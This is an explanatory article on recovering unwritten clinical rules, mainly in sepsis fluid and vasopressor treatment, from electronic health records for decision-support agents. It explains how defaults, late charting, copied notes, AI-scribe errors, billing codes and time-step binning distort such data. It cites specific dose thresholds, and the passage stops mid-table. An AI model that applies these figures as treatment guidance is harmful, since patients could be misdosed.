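# Recovering Unwritten Clinical Guidelines from Treatment Records for Decision-Support Agents

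## What unwritten clinical rules are and why records might reveal them

Doctors and nurses treat patients using both written guidelines and unwritten rules. A written guideline is a published recommendation on how to treat a defined group of patients. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines such recommendations as based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. An unwritten rule is a regular practice that clinicians follow on purpose, for the patient's safety or benefit, and that appears in no guideline.

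A decision-support agent is software that reads a patient's record and proposes, checks or prepares clinical actions. Its developers can give it every published guideline, but they can't supply the unwritten rules in the same way because nobody has a list of them. Hospitals do have electronic health records, which contain each patient's measurements, orders, treatments and notes. Clinicians who knew the unwritten rules made the decisions in those records, so it may be possible to infer the rules from the decisions.

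### Where published guidance stops

Most of the research on this question concerns sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, intravenous fluid alone no longer maintains the patient's blood pressure, so clinicians add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, such as norepinephrine or vasopressin. They measure the dose in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (μg/kg/min). More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*).

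A hypothetical 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg arrives with pneumonia, low blood pressure and signs of sepsis. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) contain 129 statements, and several apply to her. She should get at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, or 1.8 litres, in the first three hours. If her blood pressure stays low, she should get norepinephrine, with a target mean arterial pressure of 60–65 mmHg. If the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, she should also get vasopressin.

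In the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guideline (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the recommendation on vasopressin does not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it, and the writers call for further study of that dose. They also acknowledge that patients differ in how much fluid they need. The fluid recommendation includes a remark that clinicians should consider the individual patient's characteristics, but it does not list which characteristics should change the volume. Clinicians fill both gaps with their own judgement, which an agent with only the published text lacks. The Institute of Medicine also found that many guidelines do not address or apply to a significant number of patients, including those with several illnesses at once.

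The AI Clinician, though a different kind of software, illustrates what software may propose when it lacks this knowledge. This research system from Imperial College London learned to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses from the outcomes of past patients. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt it from its public code and looked for cases where its advice was far more aggressive than clinicians' practice. One was a woman recovering well from heart surgery, whose doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid. For patients in her condition, clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The rebuilt system recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 μg/kg/min.

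Such advice was rare. The system sorts patients into 750 groups by condition, and Ji and colleagues found 15 groups in which clinicians had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. The developers had tried to prevent the problem by restricting the system to decisions clinicians made fairly often, as they explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). An agent that works from guidelines would make different mistakes from one that works from outcomes, but both lack the surgeon's reason for limiting this patient's fluids.

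### Kinds of unwritten rule

The simplest kind of unwritten rule is a dose ceiling. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) puts typical vasopressor doses at 0.1–0.2 μg/kg/min and cites 0.75 as a threshold associated with higher mortality. In the paper's sepsis data, physicians exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases, while a treatment program trained without such a limit did so in 7.44%.

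A limit on sudden change restricts how much the dose can change from one time point to the next. Physicians exceeded a change of 0.75 in 2.45% of cases and the program in 21.00%, a much wider gap than for the other limit. Physicians occasionally broke each limit, so neither is absolute. Habli and colleagues saw the same risk of sudden changes in the AI Clinician, which bases each recommendation on the patient's current condition and ignores earlier ones. They add that it is unclear whether a physician's reluctance to change a treatment is always harmful.

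Other rules are triggers, the conditions for starting or stopping a treatment, such as when to add vasopressin. Prescott and colleagues report that 85.1% of their panel add vasopressin for patients on rising norepinephrine, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 μg/kg/min. They label this "In our practice", which means that it describes what panel members do and is not a recommendation. The 2021 edition gave a range of 0.25–0.5, which *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* traces to expert practice rather than randomised trials. This trigger is therefore hard to class as written or unwritten, and records would not show a single clear threshold. In one observational study that Prescott and colleagues cite, clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.37, with the middle half of cases between 0.17 and 0.69.

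A required order of steps is harder to see in any single decision. Clinicians expect to wean a patient off vasopressors and then watch the patient for a time before discharge from intensive care. In Ji and colleagues' simulations, the rebuilt AI Clinician predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor.

Exceptions to a guideline are another kind of unwritten rule. A doctor who can see that the woman with pneumonia already has too much fluid in her body may give her much less than 1.8 litres. Clinicians can make such an exception to help the patient and be mistaken about whether it helps. Prescott and colleagues cite a retrospective analysis in which patients who missed the 30 mL/kg target had higher odds of dying in hospital, including those with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease.

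The last category is local conventions. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* describes an intensive care unit that adds vasopressin when norepinephrine above 0.1 μg/kg/min fails to maintain blood pressure. This threshold is a third of the guideline panel's median. A program trained only on this unit's records would treat 0.1 as a general rule.

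Developers can write some limits by hand. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for simulated treatment, with a penalty when mean arterial pressure rises above 85 mmHg, when lactate (a sign that tissue is short of blood) rises above 2.0 mmol/L, when urine output drops below 0.5 mL/kg per hour, or when oxygen pressure in the arteries drops below 60 mmHg. All four limits concern the patient's measurements at one moment, so they don't cover the pace of a dose change, the order of steps or a local convention. Records seem most useful for finding those rules.

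### How clinicians come to share rules

The best-known account of how such rules arise comes from general practice. In *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"*, Gabbay and le May (2004) spent two years observing nine doctors, three nurses and a phlebotomist at a rural practice in the south of England, then checked their findings in an inner-city practice in the north. They never saw a clinician follow the textbook sequence of finding research evidence, appraising it and applying it to a patient. They also never saw anyone read a guideline during a consultation, except to point at a laminated copy on the wall while explaining something.

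The clinicians relied instead on what Gabbay and le May called mindlines, or "collectively reinforced, internalised tacit guidelines". They began forming these in early training and developed them through experience, brief reading and, above all, talking with trusted colleagues, often in the coffee room. For example, a doctor drafting the practice's heart failure protocol started with a local hospital's guidelines because a cardiologist she respected had led the team that produced them, and she assumed the team had used all the evidence. She added two published guidelines and her own current practice. When her colleagues debated the draft, they rarely questioned the science. They asked whether the protocol was workable, whether it suited their patients and routines, how the computer system would help or hinder it, and whether it would improve the practice's pay.

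Safety rules are hard to infer from treatment records because a mindline can combine clinical reasons with convenience, software and money, and the records don't show how much each contributed to a decision. A rule can also be wrong even if many clinicians share it. In their review *10 years of mindlines*, Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015) describe a study of clinicians in Tanzania who diagnosed malaria far too often, partly because they shared the belief that missing a case is indefensible. They followed this patient safety rule deliberately, and it produced wrong diagnoses.

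The evidence is limited to two highly regarded general practices, and Gabbay and le May knew of others where partners used online information more or hardly talked to each other. An intensive care unit also differs from a general practice as a workplace, although *Exploring How Evidence is Used in Care Through an Organizational Ethnography* has since taken up the idea in two teaching hospitals.

Asking clinicians for their rules relies on their memory. In *Applying evidence-based medicine in general practice*, doctors watched videos of their own consultations and explained their decisions. Many found it hard to recall what they had considered, and this difficulty was more common among older, experienced supervisors, whose rules would be the most useful to have. Records do not depend on clinicians recalling their reasons, but what guides clinicians may not take the form of rules. *How Knowledge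 Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* quotes a general practitioner from Gabbay and le May's later book, who thought of mindlines as "diffuse, often bending sets of influences" that vary from day to day. If so, records could still reveal a dose ceiling but might not reveal a subtle exception.

### What a record holds and leaves out

Much of the research uses versions III and IV of MIMIC, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. It contains vital signs, laboratory results, drug doses, fluid volumes and clinical notes. Ji and colleagues drew 20,090 intensive-care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III. Because the patients come from one hospital, researchers can't tell from MIMIC alone whether a pattern is a local convention or a rule that every hospital follows.

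Some facts never reach the record. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which no device logs. A program may therefore calculate that a patient needs more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient has too much. They also describe a clinician ignoring a strange blood result as a probable sampling error. The result stays in the record, often with no note that the clinician ignored it.

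Safety rules are hardest to recover when following them means leaving something out. The record shows the time and dose when a nurse gives a drug, but usually shows nothing when a doctor considers a drug and decides against it, so that decision looks the same as never having thought of the drug. Notes sometimes fill the gap. Ji and colleagues learned from the notes that their first patient was recovering from heart surgery and losing excess fluid as her doctors intended, which the table of four-hourly numbers had not made clear.

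### The vocabulary of learning from decisions

Most attempts to learn treatment from records use the terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions. For the woman with pneumonia, some hours after her arrival, the state is her recorded condition, including her blood pressure, lactate, urine output, age, and the doses she has had so far. The action is the treatment she gets next. In the AI Clinician, it is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five levels of each, for the next four hours. The reward is a number that scores the result, which in the AI Clinician is +100 if she is alive after 90 days and −100 if she is not.

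A policy is a mapping from patient states to treatments, or to probabilities of treatments. The behaviour policy is the one the clinicians in the data followed, and researchers have to estimate it from recorded choices. For instance, the heart-surgery patient's state occurred 632 times in the training data. Clinicians chose the small drip without a vasopressor 161 times and the treatment the program recommended 6 times, so the estimated behaviour policy gives these treatments probabilities of about 25% and 1%.

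A reinforcement-learning program can learn a game by trying actions and seeing what happens, but clinicians can't let it experiment on a patient in septic shock. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses only past records to learn a policy that maximises reward. Off-policy evaluation then uses similar records to estimate how an untried policy would have performed, for instance by giving more weight to patients whose clinicians acted as that policy would.

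Both methods are vulnerable to confounders, which are causes of both the treatment and the outcome. In an example from Ji and colleagues, doctors treat sick patients aggressively, but these patients still die more often than healthy ones. If the state leaves out how sick a patient is, treatment appears to cause deaths, and a policy of never treating anyone looks good.

A constraint is a limit on states or actions that a policy must respect regardless of the reward. An unwritten rule, once recovered, would most naturally enter an agent as a constraint, such as not exceeding a given dose or not discharging a patient before weaning.

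### One pattern, five causes

Suppose a hospital's records cover 100 patients with kidney failure who might have benefited from a certain drug, and 98 of them did not get it. A program that searches for unwritten rules would report this pattern. A safety rule would produce it, but so would at least four other causes.

| Cause | What happened | Data that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Failing kidneys cannot clear the drug, so clinicians avoid it | Use falls steadily as kidney function worsens; doctors stop the drug when kidneys fail and restart it on recovery; notes give the reason |
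| Habit | Senior doctors trained on another drug and reach for that one | Use differs between doctors with similar patients, and shifts when staff move |
| Stock or software restriction | The pharmacy does not stock the drug, or the ordering screen hides it | Use changes for all doctors on one date; stock lists, screen settings and logs of blocked orders |
| Recording gap | Dialysis nurses give the drug and chart it in a separate system | Pharmacy dispensing records or blood levels of the drug reveal doses that the main record lacks |
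| Patients' choices | Patients hear about the side effects and decline | Notes or consent forms document an offer and a refusal |

Counting how many similar patients with healthy kidneys got the drug is a quick first check that often settles the question. If 98 of 100 of them also went without it, the pattern has nothing to do with kidneys.

If the drug is common among the others, the five causes remain, and more records of the same kind will not separate them. The reason is elementary probability. The odds of a safety rule against, say, an ordering screen that hides the drug from kidney patients are

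$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{screen} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{rule})}{P(\text{screen-generated data})} \times \frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{screen})},$$

where the lower term of the first fraction on the right is the probability of seeing these same data if the screen were the cause. When both causes make 98 omissions in 100 equally likely, that fraction equals 1, and the odds stay where they were before anyone opened the database. A thousand more patients with the same pattern would not move them.

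Records of what doctors do after a patient's condition changes can help show why they withheld a drug. Suppose 50 patients who were not receiving the drug recover their kidney function during their stay, and doctors then start it in 40 of them. A drug shortage is unlikely to explain that pattern. A safety rule could explain it, but so could an ordering screen that checks the latest kidney test and unlocks the drug when the result improves. Distinguishing between the two requires the screen's settings or records from a hospital with different software.

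Even then the causes may overlap. Perhaps the screen hides the drug because a pharmacy committee knew that it builds up in patients with kidney failure. The restriction then enforces a safety rule, and the reason is recorded in the committee's minutes. Habits can start in a similar way, and a unit may keep avoiding a drug long after everyone who knew why has left.

Researchers who infer rules from expert behaviour face the same difficulty more generally. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers usually handle this by assuming that the reward is known and inferring only the constraints. For the kidney patients, that would mean assuming that doctors wanted nothing except the scored outcome, which rules out any influence from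 habit, stock or the patients' own wishes.

Even if the rule is real, the records cannot show that it is correct. Only two of the 100 patients got the drug, and two cases provide almost no evidence about its safety. The more strictly clinicians follow a rule, the fewer such cases there are. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as studies of how the kidneys clear the drug, or hospitals where doctors use it more freely.

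## How recording and ordering habits shape the data

A treatment decision passes through several people and computer systems before it reaches a research database. Suppose that at 3 a.m. a nurse notices that the woman with pneumonia has become confused. A doctor examines her, suspects septic shock, orders blood tests and starts norepinephrine. The nurse sets up the infusion and charts it when she has time. In the morning a junior doctor writes a progress note, and after discharge a coder assigns billing codes to the stay. At each step someone can lose, delay, copy or add information. The result may be a documentation artifact, which is a pattern in the data caused by how staff order, record, bill or process care rather than by a clinical reason.

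### The timing of a test

The doctor's suspicion prompts everything else, but the record usually has no entry for it, or for much of what the patient wants from treatment. The first trace of the suspicion is the order for blood tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much such orders reveal about a patient, apart from the results. They studied 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated in one year, 2005–06, and checked whether each was still alive three years after that year ended. They included all 272 laboratory tests, other than HIV tests, that gave a numeric result and that at least 1,000 of the patients had that year.

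The first analysis used only whether a patient had had each test, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, this alone predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of those tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and other tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient's previous test of the same kind. They had enough pairs of consecutive tests to do this for 210 of the 272 tests. For 36 of these, neither the result nor the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the remaining 174 (68%).

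The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, shows how large the effect can be. Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%) count at 4 p.m. The rate was only 78.9% for patients whose normal count came less than a day after their previous count. Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them, so the order reflects what they saw at the bedside. Patients tested at 4 a.m. are mostly inpatients, which explains part of the difference, but the difference remained after adjusting for this.

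The researchers deliberately kept their models simple and left out diagnoses and drugs, so test timing might not outperform test results in a fuller model. Some test results also follow the body's daily rhythm, and the data are two decades old.

A program could turn "tested at 3 a.m." into a rule, as a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients shows. In this ward, 100 patients are deteriorating. Doctors order a 3 a.m. test for 40 of them and for 18 of the 900 stable patients. Of the 58 patients tested, 40 (69%) are deteriorating, compared with 10% of the whole ward. A model that predicts deterioration should therefore raise an alarm when a patient is tested at that hour. But a program that learns treatment from the same records may detect that vasopressors often follow 3 a.m. tests, and require the test before starting one. If it learns from survival, it may calculate that patients do better without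 night tests and recommend waiting until morning. As Agniel and colleagues point out, no clinician would delay a test for that reason.

Both rules also fail on a ward with different habits. Hospital staff usually draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for rounds three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. If all 1,000 patients have a 3 a.m. test, only 10% of those tested are deteriorating, and the hour of the test gives no information about which ones. The same review describes a daily cycle in the glucose levels of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

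### Default orders

Ordering screens often open with a dose, a quantity or an extra test already filled in. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, includes one in which researchers made a platelet count the default after a blood transfusion. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% after it, and 7.5% once the researchers reversed the default. A program trained only on records from when the default was on would learn that clinicians usually check platelets after a transfusion, and it might treat this as a safety rule.

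Defaults also affect how much of a drug doctors prescribe. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) studied an emergency department in Memphis that removed a default of 20 tablets for its most common opioid painkiller. The median prescription fell from 20 tablets to 12, and the mean from 18.16 to 15.35. Emergency medicine residents cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, while surgical residents hardly changed theirs. Concern about opioids was growing across the country at the time, so removing the default may not explain the whole fall. The randomised trial in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* provides firmer evidence. Across 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, a default of 10 tablets significantly reduced the quantity that doctors first prescribed.

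Some prescribers accept a default by oversight. Physicians and pharmacists in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* described orders that the prescriber had never intended. Others take the default as advice. In *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, a resident said of Epic, a widely used record system, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." In both cases the record contains a number that looks like a clinical judgement but may have been chosen by whoever set up the screen.

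*Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)* is a trial of default settings in intensive care. It tests an order panel that sets the ventilator's breath size to 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight, which clinicians can change with one click. Good evidence supports small breaths, so a cluster of orders at exactly 6 would have a clinical reason behind it, but counting each order as a separate clinician's opinion would still be a mistake. In another part of the trial, clinicians must enter a reason before they can order more than 6.5 mL/kg. These entries could supply the explanations that records usually lack, although some clinicians may choose 6.5 to avoid entering a reason.

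### Giving and charting the treatment

The care a nurse gives can differ from what the doctor ordered. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, interviewed 12 nurses at a hospital in Zhejiang, China. One described agreeing with a doctor on 8 units of insulin when the written order was for 6. The nurse might give all 8 at once and the doctor would correct the order later, which made the times in the record look perfect. Another said that when a doctor's order for restraints expired, the nurses charted that they had stopped but followed an unwritten rule and kept the patient restrained because they thought it safer.

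The nurses also described charting in batches. One ticked off a whole morning's patient education at noon. Another recorded everyone in rooms 9 to 16 as lying on the left side at 10 o'clock and on the right side at 12. A program could infer from those entries a strict two-hour turning schedule that perhaps nobody followed. A third nurse said that when the ward was busy and a patient seemed fine, nurses filled in missing vital signs for an hour using values from other hours. The invented values make stable patients look even more stable. Twelve interviews at one hospital can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are.

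In *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) measured how often charted times are wrong. Observers sat in the operating rooms of a children's hospital in Wisconsin and timed six events, including the patient's arrival and the first incision. Nurses charted about half of the 1,217 events late, and 17% of the recorded times were off by more than a minute. The error rate was 1.3% when nurses charted an event immediately and 38% when they charted it more than 20 minutes late. The results were worst for the pre-procedure verification, a safety check done while the room is busy. Nurses charted it late 98% of the time and got the time wrong in 27% of cases.

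Recorded drug times are also inaccurate. In a simulated resuscitation, teams using the hospital's usual system recorded the time of the first adrenaline dose with a median error of 223 seconds, according to *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader*.

A gap of this size matters when a rule depends on the order of events. Suppose the nurse starts norepinephrine at 3:10, the woman's blood pressure recovers by 3:20, and the nurse charts the drug at 3:40. If researchers use the charting time, the doctor appears to have started a vasopressor in a patient with normal blood pressure. Many systems store both the time of the action and the time the nurse recorded it, and *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* warns that confusing the two distorts the intervals between events. Researchers can add further errors when they divide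 the record into blocks of several hours.

### Copied and AI-written notes

Much of the text in progress notes, the natural place to look for a doctor's reasons, repeats earlier documentation. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words were duplicates.

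Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) found in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* that the copied share of residents' notes in an Oregon medical intensive care unit rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 notes against the medication record, the orders and the test results, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). Most were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was getting. Others contradicted the treatment. In one note, the doctors were "holding quetiapine", a sedating antipsychotic, while the patient was still receiving it. In another, they were stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, when they had restarted it. Copying may not have caused all 521 errors, since of the error types only out-of-date statements became more common as the copied share rose.

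Checking whether the notes give a reason is one of the better tests for a safety rule, but copying makes it less reliable. If a doctor writes once that a patient should avoid a drug because of failing kidneys, and colleagues copy the sentence for ten days, a program may count one opinion as ten. It may also keep counting new copies after the kidneys have recovered. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) recommends that software give heavily duplicated notes less weight or draw no conclusion from them.

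AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct, are a newer source of error. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a 2024 trial in which 31 volunteer physicians in California checked 356 drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft included the phrase "increase dose if symptoms improve", which contradicted the treatment plan. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a similar error at a cardiology clinic, where a draft included advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient mentioned their cancer treatment.

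Doctors correct many of these mistakes before signing, but the physicians in California made no changes to 14.9% of the drafts that had editing data. An invented instruction that they miss is especially dangerous for rule recovery because it already has the form of a rule, with a condition and an action.

Doctors' own notes are also incomplete. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI-written and doctor-written notes, each pair from the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). Almost all this evidence comes from outpatient clinics. In mid-2026, researchers were still testing whether such scribes are feasible for intensive care rounds (*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care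 Unit Rounds*).

### Billing codes

Billing codes are convenient for finding patients with a given illness, but payment rules can affect which diagnoses get recorded. *Too Sick to be True?* reports that after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, announced a change in how it pays skilled nursing facilities, the facilities recorded 7.1% more diagnoses per patient and a standard score of accompanying illnesses rose by 13.6%, beyond the trend in hospitals. AI scribes may also increase the number of recorded diagnoses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite an oncology practice in Texas where recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. They caution that the extra diagnoses may be real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out. Either way, patients would appear sicker in a program's comparison of records from before and after the scribe was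 introduced.

Severity scores can be distorted in the same way. One of the nurses in Zhejiang admitted to scoring patients at 18 or below on a pressure-ulcer risk scale, where lower means higher risk, because the hospital could charge for prevention only at those scores. Another raised patients' risk scores so that doctors would agree to restraints. A program would treat the high score as the reason for the restraints, although the nurse had decided on them first.

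Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, explain how selecting patients by billing code can make a treatment look better than it is. Doctors can treat sepsis with crystalloids, which are cheap salt solutions, or add albumin, a blood protein. Because albumin is expensive, patients who get it are more likely to receive a billing code for sepsis. Among patients on crystalloids alone, only the most severe cases get the code.

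Suppose, for example, that 100 patients get albumin and 100 get only crystalloids. In each group, half are severely ill, with a 40% risk of death, and half are mildly ill, with a 10% risk. Albumin doesn't change these risks, so 25 patients die in each group. The hospital codes all 100 albumin patients as having sepsis, but only the 50 severely ill patients on crystalloids. A researcher who selects patients by the code finds 25% mortality with albumin and 40% without it. Albumin seems to prevent more than a third of deaths, and a program could easily turn this false result into a rule to give albumin. In pooled randomised trials that Doutreligne and colleagues cite, adding albumin had no effect on mortality in sepsis overall.

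### Which patients reach the database

Researchers usually drop patients whose records are too thin to analyse. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) tested whether this changes the kind of patient who remains. They studied 10,000 people who had anaesthesia at three New York hospitals, using the general health grade that the anaesthetist gave each one. Anaesthetists base this grade partly on examining the patient, so it depends less on how full the record is. In the previous year, patients in class 4, whose disease constantly threatens their life, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as healthy patients in class 1. Both figures are adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission.

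A quarter of the 10,000 patients had no laboratory results in that year, and more than half had no medication orders. A study that requires both would exclude many healthy people, and rules learned from the remaining patients might not suit those excluded. Records can also be thin because a patient gets care elsewhere, a problem that Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) raise in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*. A hospital might seem to avoid prescribing a drug when the patient already gets it from another clinic.

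Sicker patients have more data on average, but those who die quickly may have almost none. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues discovered this in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (2011), when they used hospital records to repeat a well-known 1997 study of pneumonia. That study sorted patients into five classes of severity, with class I the healthiest, and reported the mortality of each. In the 18,715 cases that Hripcsak and colleagues extracted by computer, class I had almost twice the mortality of class II.

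The researchers read cases by hand and found that many patients did not have pneumonia. Others had arrived with severe pneumonia and died in the emergency department, where staff had spent little time writing down symptoms. Because their records listed no symptoms, the computer had put them in the healthiest class. There were few such patients, but they had a large effect on the mortality rate of a class in which hardly anyone should die.

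The researchers then kept only patients with a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, if they had been admitted, a discharge summary. Very short stays did not require a summary, so this removed patients who died soon after arrival. It left 1,935 cases, about a tenth of the total, and their mortality no longer differed significantly from the 1997 results. Mortality in the most severe class was still somewhat lower than in the original study, though, perhaps because the filter had removed some of the sickest patients. Researchers looking for unwritten rules have no earlier study to check their results against. A program that treats missing symptoms as normal would learn that healthy people with pneumonia often die suddenly, and might recommend aggressive treatment for patients who need very little.

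### Useful for prediction, misleading as rules

Many of these artifacts do no harm in a model that only predicts. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the blood tests of 3,905 patients in Munich. They scored it by how often it ranks a patient who develops a complication above one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The full model scored 0.734. A version given only the number of tests and the period they covered, with no results, still scored 0.649. The researchers regard the timing of tests as part of the signal. That is reasonable for prediction, because it doesn't matter there why frequent testing and complications go together.

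A rule has to describe something that helps the patient when an agent follows it, and a pattern that merely accompanies illness does not. A test ordered at 3 a.m. may be a sign of illness but does not cause it, so cancelling the test would not make the patient better. Doutreligne and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer program that relied on the marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks helped it predict cancer because a doctor had already found those moles suspicious.

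Even prediction gets worse when a model moves to another hospital. On MIMIC-IV, the Munich model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.56 for bacterial infections and from 0.75 to 0.56 for fungal infections, but only from 0.74 to 0.69 for kidney disease. The drops corresponded to differences in how the hospitals code diagnoses.

Researchers can detect many artifacts if they have more than the clinical data.

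| Artifact | False rule it could produce | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Night tests for worrying patients | Start treatment because of the hour of the test | Compare with wards that test everyone early in the morning |
| Default dose or test | Clinicians consider this dose or test the safest | Look for a jump on the date the screen changed |
| Late charting | Start a vasopressor once blood pressure is normal | Compare the action time, the filing time and the infusion pump's log |
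| Copied reason | Keep avoiding a drug after the kidneys recover | Measure overlap with earlier notes and compare with the drugs given |
| Codes that follow payment | Give albumin to patients with sepsis | Identify sepsis from measurements, and look for jumps when payment rules change |

Comparing records from before and after a software change is often the most informative check, provided nothing else changed at the same time. The platelet study is convincing because the researchers switched the default on and then off again. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, researchers lowered the default for patients having their tonsils out and deliberately did not tell the surgeons. More prescriptions then carried the new number, which a training campaign or a change of medical opinion could hardly explain. The same method could work for AI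 scribes. The MIMIC-IV records that Doutreligne and colleagues used end in 2019, before hospitals widely adopted these tools, so those records could serve as a baseline for phrases that appear only in later notes.

Comparing hospitals is less conclusive. A pattern found in only one hospital could be an artifact or a real local convention, such as one unit's unusually low threshold for adding vasopressin. Even a pattern found in all of them could be an artifact, because they may use the same software with the same defaults.

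Some artifacts cannot be detected from the records. Once the doctor has corrected the insulin order, the order, the dose and the times all agree. The restrained patient's chart is equally consistent, and neither comparing it with a second hospital's records nor checking software dates would expose the artifact. Researchers would have to watch the nurses at work or ask them, as Wang and colleagues did.

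## How dividing records into time steps can reverse cause and effect

Even when nurses chart every dose and measurement at the right time, researchers can lose the order of events while preparing the data. Most divide each patient's stay into equal intervals, called time steps, and summarise what happened in each one. A drug and the fall in blood pressure that prompted it often end up in the same time step, and the summary doesn't show which came first. A program may then learn that doctors give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure, or that the drug makes blood pressure fall.

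### Why researchers use equal intervals

Entries in a hospital record are made at irregular times. A nurse may chart blood pressure every hour, the laboratory may measure lactate twice a day, and a doctor changes a dose whenever the patient needs it. Reinforcement learning's standard model is the Markov decision process, in which a state leads to an action and then to a new state at regular time steps. Dividing the record into equal intervals creates these steps. It also assigns an action to every step, including those in which nobody changed the treatment.

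Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care. In 43 of them, the researchers had converted the data to standard intervals, ranging from 10 minutes to six months. Four hours was the most common interval, used in 16 studies. It is close to universal in sepsis research. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which used four-hour steps, and trace the practice to the AI Clinician. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, so four hours can contain several rounds of treatment and response.

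Researchers usually average the measurements in each window to get the state. Sun and Tang follow the AI Clinician in defining the action as the total volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window. Researchers must then choose whether to pair each action with the state from the same window or from the one before it.

### One fall in blood pressure, paired two ways

Suppose the woman with pneumonia is receiving norepinephrine at 0.10 μg/kg/min, and her mean arterial pressure has been 70 mmHg at every hourly reading since 04:00. At 09:00 it falls to 50. At 09:10 the nurse doubles the dose to 0.20, and by 10:00 the pressure is back at 70, where it stays. The readings in the 08:00 to 12:00 window are 70, 50, 70 and 70, which average 65. The windows before and after both average 70.

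| Pairing | State | Action | Next state | What a program could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
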